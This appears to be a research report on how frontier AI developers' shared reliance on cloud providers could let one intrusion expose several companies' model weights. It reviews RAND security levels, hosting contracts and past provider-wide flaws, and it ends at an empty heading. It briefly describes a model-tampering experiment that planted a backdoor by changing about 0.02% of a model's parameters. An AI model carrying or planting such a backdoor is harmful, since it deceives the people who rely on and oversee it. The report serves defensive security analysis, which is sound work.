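# Correlated exposure when several frontier AI developers depend on the same cloud provider

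## Model weights, cloud providers and the question of shared exposure

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the best current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several of them train, store or sell their models on equipment owned by hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Google is both a frontier developer and a hyperscaler. Competing firms therefore keep their most valuable files with the same few suppliers, and someone who broke into one supplier might be able to steal several developers' models. Whether such a theft is possible, and how its likelihood and harm compare with those of separate thefts, depend on what the files are and who can read them.

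### What weights are, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement.

The usual starting point on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of expensive training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves avoid that expense, but they still need the model's architecture (how the weights are combined), which they may be able to infer from the weights. They also need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token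 is a word or part of one). These prices are old and the models long overtaken, but there is little reason to think the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a stolen one has gone away.

Someone who steals model weights copies them, so the developer still has its own file and may not notice the theft. While a model runs only on machines the developer controls, the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a similar warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA about models whose developers publish the weights. The companies say that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, and that the original provider can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere. The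 same is true of a stolen model, though fewer people may have it at first. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked" by 2024, citing press accounts of a Meta model and a Mistral model.

### How weights come to lie with a cloud provider

Weights first reach a cloud provider's machines during training, when a developer rents thousands of chips and the training program regularly saves a copy of the weights so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The provider's disks also store finished models, earlier versions and variants. To serve a model, meaning to answer users' requests, the chips must hold the weights in memory, often in many buildings at once. The provider may also resell the developer's model to its own customers through its catalogue. Developers differ in how much of this training, storage, serving and resale they hand to a hyperscaler,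 and under what contract terms.

Each route can leave behind another copy of the weights. RAND listed 38 ways attackers might get at weights, and one is through an additional, less secure copy. Protecting the main store well does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

Cloud customers mostly share equipment. Each customer is a tenant, whose data and programs run on the provider's infrastructure alongside those of other customers, sometimes on the same servers. The U.S. Treasury's *The Financial Services Sector’s Adoption of Cloud Services* describes how providers group their data centres into zones and the zones into regions, such as the US east coast, and try to isolate each region so that two are unlikely to fail together. This isolation helps against floods and power cuts, but it does not stop a person with valid credentials for both regions.

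Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects them as they move between machines. Key management means creating keys, storing them and deciding who may use them. It matters more than the encryption itself, because an intruder who can get the key service to unlock a file doesn't need to break the cipher. Some customers keep their keys outside the provider's control (customer-held keys), so the provider's stored copy is unreadable without the customer.

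Stored model weights must ordinarily be decrypted before a chip can calculate with them. Confidential computing, also called encryption in use, relies on hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator during processing. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth among the most important things for the field to work on. In mid-2024, RAND thought it promising but not ready for production, and gaps remain. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the host computer's processor, and that commercial designs do not aim to withstand physical attack.

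Cloud providers and their customers divide security work under an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. When a customer rents bare infrastructure, the provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the boundaries between tenants, while the customer secures the operating systems and applications it installs. When a customer buys finished software, the provider secures nearly everything except the customer's own access. A developer that trains models on rented machines is close to the first case. When the provider resells a developer's models, it presumably takes on more of the responsibility, because it runs the service. The Treasury found that many security incidents come from customers' configuration mistakes, and such a mistake normally exposes only one tenant.

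The provider runs its own systems to control what all its tenants can do. When a developer's engineer starts a machine, opens a stored file or requests a key, an identity service checks who the engineer is and what they may do, and a management service then carries out the request. Much of the boundary between tenants consists of settings in these services, together with the virtualization software that divides one physical machine among several customers. The Treasury counts identity management, virtualization and the domain name system (the internet's address book) among the "lynchpin" services on which many other cloud services depend. An intruder who can forge the identity service's approvals may gain access to any customer that relies on it, rather than only the one whose password was stolen. This would be a provider-wide compromise, meaning an intrusion into the provider's own systems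 that gives access to more than one tenant. Tenants cannot easily judge this danger themselves, and several financial institutions told the Treasury that they wanted to know more about providers' internal software dependencies and test results.

### Outage, theft and tampering

Security specialists divide cloud failures into losses of availability, confidentiality and integrity.

During an outage, the weights stay intact and secret, but nobody can use them until service returns. Everyone notices the outage, and a developer that uses several providers may be able to move its users to another one in the meantime.

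When model weights are stolen, service continues as usual. The harm starts when the copy leaves the provider's systems, and it can't be undone. Although using a second provider can reduce the harm from an outage, it increases exposure to theft, because thieves need only one copy and have another place to get it.

Tampering means changing the weights so that the model behaves differently, perhaps only in response to a particular trigger. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by altering only about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Behavioural tests may well miss such a change, so Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signing, which lets the recipient confirm that a file matches the one its maker released. A developer that discovers tampering can restore a clean copy, and having one at a second provider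 might help.

RAND's 2024 report covers theft but not availability or integrity, while Thiergart and colleagues cover all three. Lawmakers have also begun to distinguish between these risks. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, an Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. The Treasury's study is mainly about keeping financial services running, so its conclusions on spreading work across providers need checking before anyone applies them to theft.

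### Concentration and correlated exposure

Concentration is how much of an activity depends on a few providers. Cloud computing is highly concentrated. The Treasury cites worldwide revenue shares for rented infrastructure in 2021 of nearly 39% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 7% for Google. But concentration does not by itself mean that losses would coincide. Suppose five developers all keep their weights with one provider, each holds its own keys where the provider cannot reach them, and thieves get in only by deceiving a particular developer's staff. Concentration would be total, but a theft from one developer would not make a theft from another more likely.

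Developers have correlated exposure when a loss at one makes a loss at another more likely because both depend on the same thing. That shared dependency can be software as well as a cloud provider. Heartbleed, for example, was a flaw in OpenSSL, which many servers use to encrypt internet traffic. It became public in 2014, and attackers had reportedly exploited it for months before that. Two companies using different providers on different continents could both have been vulnerable. Moving developers onto separate providers therefore removes some of their shared weaknesses but not others.

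### The RAND security levels

Most discussion of how well a developer protects its weights uses a five-level scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defined each level by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop, and listed measures for reaching it. The table shows the attackers and a few of the measures relevant to cloud hosting.

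| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Cloud providers' data centres; best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only; all keys in a key management system; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Centralised storage; interfaces that make copying hard; supply-chain security to match the developer's own |
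| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; very few trusted suppliers |

Using a cloud provider helps at the lowest of RAND's security levels (SLs), because a modern platform by itself gives a small organisation a good deal of protection. The highest levels leave little room for shared infrastructure. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed considerably about the levels above. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. Estimates of developers' current levels are mostly guesswork. In *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's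 website, the speaker estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and added that nobody states this publicly.

Each rating on the scale also covers only one organisation. Two developers could both reach SL3 and still share a weakness at their common provider that neither rating would reveal.

Later work has mostly extended the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) added a parallel set of levels for research techniques and know-how, which are harder to keep in one place than weights. It also renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level". The top level has changed most. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it, and in March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security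 staff from frontier developers and data-centre operators.

That draft puts weights in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single physical facility, on a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent a large copy from leaving even if other defences fail. The design covers training, development and internal use. A model sold to the public through a cloud catalogue could hardly run inside an enclave, so a developer might meet the standard for its most sensitive model while its commercial models stayed with a hyperscaler.

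### The argument in four premises

The worry about shared providers is really a chain of claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. Developers share providers. It is not enough that two companies both have accounts with Amazon, say. Both must keep weights there, and in parts of the provider's estate that one intrusion could reach.
2. Some compromises reach many tenants. If intruders only ever got in through one customer's mistakes, a common provider would add little to the danger.
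3. Such a compromise would yield weights and not merely access. An intruder who reads a developer's e-mail has access and no weights. To steal a model the intruder must find the file, get it in readable form and move what may be terabytes of data without someone stopping the transfer.
4. Losing several models together is worse than losing them singly. This is less obvious than it sounds, since a thief who already has one frontier model may gain little from another that does much the same things.

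The first three premises together imply that one underlying event could lead to the theft of two or more developers' weights, but not that such joint theft is likely. Its likelihood depends partly on how many places hold each developer's weights and how often each kind of break-in happens. The third premise seems the most open to doubt, because encryption, customer-held keys and limits on outgoing data can all prevent an intruder inside the provider's systems from getting usable weights. The fourth premise is about harm, and it could be true even if joint theft were very rare.

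## Which developers keep weights with which providers

Most frontier developers appear to share at least one cloud provider with a rival, though outsiders can rarely confirm that the provider's machines hold both companies' weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best documented because a company that sells shares to the public must disclose its large contracts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) made the company's contracts public on 26 October, and Anthropic amended the figures in November. The evidence for the other developers is mostly company announcements and press reports from 2025, so some of those arrangements may have grown or lapsed.

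### The hosting table

Besides the three hyperscalers, the table includes Oracle, a software company with a large cloud business, and CoreWeave and Nscale, which rent out AI chips. It also includes SpaceX's AI arm, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which is a developer as well as a provider.

"Firm" means the developer or the provider has said that the developer's models run on the provider's cloud. "Probable" means this seems to follow from a contract, a sales listing or a press report. A dash means there is no known arrangement, though one may exist.

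| Developer | Provider | Training | Serving | Resale | Weights there? | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AWS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Firm | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google Cloud | Likely | Likely | Yes | Firm | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Azure | Unclear | Likely | Yes | Probable | 2026 |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Unclear | Unclear | – | Probable | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nscale | Not yet | Not yet | – | Not before late 2027 | 2026 |
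| OpenAI | Azure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Firm | 2025 |
| OpenAI | AWS | Likely | Yes | Yes | Firm | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Yes | Yes | – | Firm | 2025 |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Likely | Likely | – | Probable | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Google Cloud | Unclear | Likely | – | Probable | 2025 |
| Google | Google Cloud (its own) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Firm | 2026 |
| Meta | CoreWeave | Unclear | Unclear | – | Probable | 2025 |
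| Meta | Google Cloud | Unclear | Unclear | – | Probable | 2025 |
| xAI | SpaceXAI (its own) | Yes | Yes | – | Firm | 2026 |
| xAI | Azure | – | Likely | Yes | Probable | 2025 |
| xAI | Oracle | In the past | Likely | Yes | Probable | 2025 |
| Mistral | AWS, Azure, Google Cloud | Unclear | Likely | Yes | Probable | 2025 |

OpenAI began training on Azure after Microsoft first invested in it in 2019, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. In July 2025 OpenAI said it was running early training and serving work at a Texas site equipped by Oracle. By that September it had signed contracts with CoreWeave worth up to $22.4 billion, and its published list of suppliers included Google Cloud. In November 2025 OpenAI and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement and said OpenAI would start using Amazon's machines immediately.

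Meta does most of its work in its own data centres, but in 2025 it agreed to buy up to $14.2 billion of capacity from CoreWeave and reportedly signed a contract with Google Cloud worth more than $10 billion. Elon Musk said in 2024 that xAI had trained its Grok 2 model on chips rented from Oracle. Oracle and Microsoft began selling Grok models in 2025. Mistral, a French developer, sells its models through all three hyperscalers.

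If we count only the firm entries, AWS and Google Cloud each hold the weights of two of the six developers, and Azure, Oracle and SpaceXAI each hold the weights of one. Of the fifteen possible pairs of developers, only two share a provider. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep weights at AWS, and Anthropic and Google both keep weights at Google Cloud.

With the probable entries included, Google Cloud hosts five developers, Azure four, AWS three, and Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI two each. Thirteen of the fifteen pairs of developers share at least one provider, and Anthropic and OpenAI share all three hyperscalers. Five of those thirteen pairs involve Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, leaving less to steal. Without Mistral, eight of ten pairs share a provider.

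At least two important pairs of developers, and probably most pairs, therefore share a provider, as the argument's first premise states. But the argument also requires that one intrusion could reach both developers' weights, and a shared provider is only rough evidence of that. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*, Amazon built a data centre in Indiana exclusively for Anthropic. OpenAI's weights are presumably not there, although Amazon may well control access to the data centre through the same identity and management services it uses elsewhere.

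### How much computing power Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic's commitments kept growing while it prepared to sell shares. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story from late September, cited figures from a confidential draft of the prospectus: at least $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and up to $84.5 billion for xAI. The Amazon figure was the same in the public filing of 26 October, but the Google minimum had risen to $114.5 billion, the Microsoft figure to $44.9 billion and the SpaceXAI maximum to $120.5 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reported.

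An amendment on 2 November raised the Google minimum again. The figures below come mainly from Infobae's account of it in *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | About $161 billion | Not given |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
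| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | From November 2026 |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | To 2033 |
| Lambda (another firm that rents out AI chips) | $41.3 billion | To 2034 |

The total, including smaller contracts and leases, was $895.4 billion on 2 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that it had reached $900.9 billion by the amendment of 10 November. The total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips that Anthropic expects to take between 2028 and 2031.

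Amazon, Google and Microsoft together account for only 31% of these obligations, according to Mint, so a study of those three alone would miss most of the capacity Anthropic is buying. But Anthropic will spend most of the money years from now, and the three may well have a larger share of the machines it uses today.

### Why a contract or a sales listing is weak evidence

A contract can give a developer the right to use machines that do not exist yet. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* describes a site in West Virginia that should start operating by late 2027, so the Nscale commitment is not evidence of where weights are now. Infobae reports that about $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, so some of those machines may never hold a model.

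The SpaceXAI contract is better evidence, because payments have begun. SpaceX stated in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that the capacity would increase during May and June 2026 at a reduced fee. Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic as saying it expects to have all of the capacity in December. Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it has, so it is unlikely to leave these chips idle, and running a model on them requires loading the model's weights. This is an inference, however, and it does not show which models run there.

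Outsiders also can't work out from the accounts which provider does what. Anthropic treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how that power is divided, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which summarises a Fortune article, describes software that Anthropic wrote to distribute work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A company with such software could move a model to a different provider without outsiders noticing.

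A sales listing is weak evidence that a cloud provider holds a model's weights. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud catalogue, the provider can bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic even if the model runs elsewhere.

Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, seems to be an example of this. Claude became available there in preview in November 2025. According to Anthropic's documentation for the preview, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure while Azure handled access and billing, so Microsoft was selling Claude without necessarily holding a copy of its weights.

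That may since have changed. UA.News lists Microsoft among the companies already supplying Anthropic with computing power, although the minimum commitment to Microsoft starts only in November 2026. Some of Claude's weights are probably on Azure machines by now or soon will be, but the Foundry listing is poor evidence for this.

Listings also cover only released models. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the roughly $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Some of that $5.9 billion must have gone to unreleased models, whose weights a thief might want most.

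The public record may also omit some providers. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, according to Infobae, which does not name the sellers. The sellers may be Anthropic's usual suppliers, or companies not listed in any table may hold copies of Claude.

### The dispute over where Claude's weights are

The most detailed public argument that Claude's weights are widely scattered comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He posted it there the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. The post challenged Anthropic over its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling more capable models. Under the policy's "ASL-3" security standard, Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

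Habryka noted that Amazon and Google offered Claude in long lists of regions. Answering requests there requires machines with the weights in memory, so he concluded that Anthropic had shipped the weights to many ordinary data centres. He extended this conclusion to Microsoft because of the Foundry announcement. A senior executive at any of the three companies could then give an espionage team physical access to those machines. He thought a competent team could extract the weights, so he concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

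Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including cloud environments. He declined to discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the policy did not cover this threat, because a 14 May revision had excluded "sophisticated insiders", people with access to the systems that process weights.

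The exchange then mostly concerned whether a cloud company's employee can be an Anthropic "insider". Habryka thought Karnofsky's reading would make the word cover 2,000 or 3,000 people instead of perhaps 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he meant only people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not believe thousands of people at the partner companies had it. He thought most people with access worked for Anthropic.

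Both sides of the argument over the policy took for granted that copies of Claude were on cloud providers' machines. Nobody from Anthropic denied it, and Karnofsky's answer seems to assume that at least a few people at the partner companies have authorised access to the weights. This is consistent with a May 2026 statement, published by the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026), in which Anthropic called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

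The number of data centres is much less certain. A cloud company can accept a request in one region and forward it to machines in another, so a long list of regions doesn't mean that each one holds a copy of the weights. The Microsoft part of the argument was the weakest because of how Anthropic described the Foundry preview. Another commenter disputed a separate point, that someone could get usable weights out of those machines, by citing hardware that Amazon designed to keep its own staff out.

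### Providers that compete with their tenants

Anthropic rents computing capacity from companies that make rival models. Google, the clearest case, supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud capacity, sells Claude to its own customers, and develops the competing Gemini models. Mint reports that Google should own about 13% of Anthropic after the share sale. Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, in its filing, described its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warned that they could see its prices and commercial terms. This warning concerns business information and doesn't imply that the providers can read Anthropic's weights.

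SpaceXAI began renting out data centre capacity more recently. The agreements quoted by Willison give Anthropic capacity in Colossus and Colossus II, which xAI built to train its own Grok models. The price was at first $1.25 billion a month, and after later agreements Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which compete, therefore probably both have weights in these data centres, which SpaceXAI runs.

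The obvious worry is that a cloud provider steals the weights of a developer it hosts. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would think trying to steal a competitor's weights was worth the risk within the following year. He compared it to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which executives did something plainly criminal under commercial pressure. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve it, and another critic said that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain. The 6% is one person's guess, and nobody has much evidence to check it against.

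An outsider could also steal several developers' weights together, even if the provider is honest. When the provider is itself a developer, its staff administer the machines that hold its own weights, and a customer's weights may be on similar machines nearby. An outsider who got deep enough into Google's systems might be able to reach the weights of both Gemini and Claude. How far Google separates the two internally is not public.

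### When two providers rent from a third

Two developers with no provider in common may still depend on the same company through their providers' suppliers. The computer scientist Bryan Ford described the general problem in *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012). Cloud services are built in layers, and each company sees little of the layers beneath its own suppliers. A customer who buys from two providers to reduce risk may find that both rely on one underlying service and fail together. Ford compared this to financial crashes, in which investments that had looked independent all lost value at once.

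OpenAI could appear to use three providers, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave, while some of its work with each ended up in CoreWeave's data centres. OpenAI rents from CoreWeave directly. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Reuters reported in June 2025 that CoreWeave would also supply capacity to Google, which would sell it on to OpenAI.

Nscale and Lambda, which have large contracts with Anthropic, both agreed in late 2025 to supply Microsoft too. Capacity that Anthropic rents from Microsoft could similarly come from a company Anthropic also pays directly, and Microsoft could be using the same company to serve OpenAI. No public document shows that this has happened, but the table above would not include it if it had.

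Ford was writing mainly about failures, and not every shared supplier matters for theft. Two data centres on the same power line may lose power together, but the electricity company cannot copy a model. Financial links usually do not let anyone copy a model either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes Anthropic leasing more than a gigawatt of Google chips and getting five data centres through Fluidstack, a data-centre company. Other companies borrowed the money to build those data centres, and Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying its rent. That guarantee is a financial obligation and does not give Google a login to the machines.

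The suppliers that matter for weight theft are those that administer the servers, control access to them or handle the hardware. Anthropic's plan for its own capacity is hard to classify on this basis. UA.News describes a strategy that the company calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and day-to-day operation of data centres while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Protecting the weights might then not involve a hyperscaler's identity service. But the companies operating the data centres would have staff close to the hardware, and may also work for other developers.

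### Simultaneous outages as evidence of a shared host

In September 2026 the press blamed Azure, without confirmation, for outages at rival chatbots. Services that fail together may share a host, but this unconfirmed claim is not a safe basis for any entry in the table.

Competing chatbots can fail at the same time for reasons unrelated to where their weights are stored. On 18 November 2025, many users could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up web traffic. Cloudflare's incident report attributed the fault to a change in database permissions, which made a file used by its bot-detection system grow too large. Cloudflare handles traffic between users and the chatbots, and it does not need a copy of either model to do this. An outage at one chatbot may also send so many users to another that the second slows down or fails.

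Even a confirmed fault at Azure would not show where the weights are stored, since a chatbot might use Azure only for logins or for storing conversations. To find out, Microsoft or the developers would have to identify which service failed and what the chatbots were using it for.

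## How many customers past cloud compromises reached

Past break-ins show better than outages what one failure at a cloud provider can expose. The argument's second premise is that some compromises reach many tenants, and at least one has. In 2023, spies used a single stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations. In the other well-documented cases, researchers found the flaw, and no attacker is known to have used it.

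The table lists six failures on the provider's side. In most of them, an intruder could have reached far more customers than anyone is known to have reached.

| Failure | What customers shared | Customers within reach | Known abuse | How long | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Sign-in system | Essentially every Exchange Online account | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | At least six weeks | A customer |
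| Entra ID, 2025 | Identity service | Nearly every tenant | None found | Unknown; fixed three days after the report | Outside researcher |
| Cosmos DB, 2021 | Database service | Thousands of companies | None reported | Perhaps two years | Outside researchers |
| Cosmos DB, 2025 | Database service | Every database in the service | None found | Unknown; entry point blocked in two days | Outside researchers |
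| AWS code library, 2025 | Software behind the AWS Console | Potentially all Console users | None reported | Unknown; closed within 48 hours | Outside researchers |
| Cloudflare Containers, 2026 | Disk space | Customers on the same server | None found | Unknown | Outside researchers |

### The stolen Microsoft key

When someone signs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token signed with a secret key. Other services check the signature and let the holder in, so anyone who has the key can make tokens in other people's names. In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, was using such a key to read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined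 major incidents.

The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for personal accounts, such as Hotmail's. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys altogether after the manual process caused a large outage that year. It had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. Because of a separate error, Exchange Online also accepted the key for business and government accounts, so the group could reach essentially every mailbox in the service. Microsoft's attempt to avoid outages had made theft easier. A developer that adds a second provider similarly reduces its exposure to outages but increases its exposure to theft.

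The group opened very few of those mailboxes. The 22 organisations included the US State and Commerce departments, four foreign government bodies and three private companies, and the group downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group held back on purpose, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of discovery. The number of victims is therefore a poor guide to what an intruder could have done. A thief who wanted AI models would know which tenants to enter and would need only a handful.

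State Department analysts, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June. They caught it because the department paid for a premium licence that logged access to individual mail items, and its staff had written their own alert to search those logs. Few if any of the other victims had the same logs. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June. It dated the first break-in to 15 May, but it normally kept logs for only 30 days, so the group may have started earlier.

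Nobody has established how the group got the key, though Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

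The Board judged that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that other large providers had controls Microsoft lacked, so an exact repeat at AWS or Google is less likely. But the attackers are persistent. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, which broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009. Investigators found that the Aurora group had looked for the source code of login systems and for where companies kept their signing keys. Researchers also connect Storm-0558 with the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, whose login devices tens of millions of people used.

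### The Entra ID flaw

Entra ID is the identity service for Microsoft's business customers. Whoever administers an organisation's Entra ID directory can take control of its mail, its files and everything it runs in Azure.

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that an old interface to Microsoft's Entra ID failed to check which customer a certain internal credential came from. As he describes in *One Token to rule them all*, a credential from his own test tenant let him act as any user, including an administrator, in other tenants. He tried this only on tenants he had permission to use, but he expected it to work everywhere except, probably, in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for particular countries.

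An attacker could have given himself rights over a developer's Azure machines and storage in this way, but whether he could then have read the weights would depend on who held the encryption keys. Attacks could also have spread between companies, because companies often invite outsiders such as consultants into their tenants as guests, and each guest's record contained what an attacker needed to impersonate that person at his or her own company. Mollema estimated that an attacker moving from guest to guest could, within minutes, gather the information needed to take over most of the world's tenants. Microsoft's own tenant would probably be among the first. Mollema tested the individual steps but not the spread, so the estimate may be too high.

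Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it by 17 July. *CVE-2025-55241*, MITRE's entry for the flaw in the industry's public catalogue, gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and classifies it as affecting a hosted service. Customers had nothing to install, and before the fix no setting available to them would have kept an attacker out.

Tom Gallagher, a vice president at Microsoft's security response centre, told the technology news site The Stack that the company had found no evidence of abuse. This is only moderately reassuring because, according to Mollema, Microsoft's systems did not log the issuing of these credentials, and an intruder could read a tenant's directory through the old interface without leaving a trace. Changes usually left a record, but anyone who didn't know what to look for would have taken them for the work of a legitimate administrator. Microsoft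 based its finding on internal data that customers cannot inspect.

### Two flaws in Cosmos DB

Cosmos DB is a Microsoft service that stores the data behind companies' websites and applications. In August 2021, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found keys to the Cosmos DB databases of thousands of companies, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Azure flaw exposed 'thousands' of customer databases*. Security Magazine reported that the flaw affected only databases that accepted outside connections and had a notebook feature switched on. Microsoft had added the feature in 2019.

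Four years later Wiz found a flaw with no such limits. *CosmosEscape*, published in July 2026, describes a single secret key that could retrieve the access key of any Cosmos DB account in any region. The key also gave access to regional directories of accounts, so an attacker could have looked up a particular organisation and then read or changed its databases. Neither isolation between regions nor a customer's own network restrictions would have prevented this.

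An intruder could also have reached Microsoft's own databases, including some belonging to Entra ID, Teams and Copilot. A developer is unlikely to keep terabytes of weights in Cosmos DB, so the link to Entra ID is more worrying. An intruder who could alter an identity service's data might be able to reach files stored elsewhere. Wiz raised the possibility of attacks on other services but did not report trying one.

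Wiz told Microsoft about the flaw on 20 November 2025. Microsoft blocked the entry point within two days but did not finish rebuilding the system and eliminating the key until July 2026. Microsoft says its access logs show no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests. The Hacker News' *Azure Cosmos DB Flaw Exposed Platform-Wide Key That Could Access Any Database* (2026) notes that nobody has said publicly when the flaw first appeared or how far back Microsoft's review went.

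The disclosure also lists no CVE number, the identifier for a flaw in the industry's catalogue. The Cyber Safety Review Board had complained that providers do not always register flaws they can fix without their customers' help. Any count from public sources is therefore probably too low.

### Flaws with a longer or narrower path

In January 2026 Wiz's *CodeBreach* described a way to take over some of the repositories where AWS keeps its public code. One held a library used by the AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts. Cybersecurity Dive reported Wiz's estimate that about two-thirds of cloud environments contain this library. To reach those environments, an attacker would still have had to put malicious code into the library and get it distributed before anyone noticed. According to the trade magazine CRN, AWS fixed the flaw within 48 hours.

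The flaw that Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September let one customer read some of another's data, but it did not give access to the whole platform. Cloudflare's Containers service, which runs customers' programs on shared servers, did not wipe disk space before giving it to the next customer. According to SC Media's *Cloudflare Containers vulnerability allowed data leakage*, researchers at Accomplish could recover up to 60 kilobytes that a previous customer on the same server had left behind. That is far too little to contain a model, but it could easily include a password.

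Microsoft accounts for four of the six failures in the table, and Google Cloud for none. This is weak evidence that Google is safer. Researchers choose which providers to examine, and Wiz, which found three of the six failures, now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to CNA's *Cyber firm Wiz says flaw could have led to mass exposure*.

### Customers who made the same mistake

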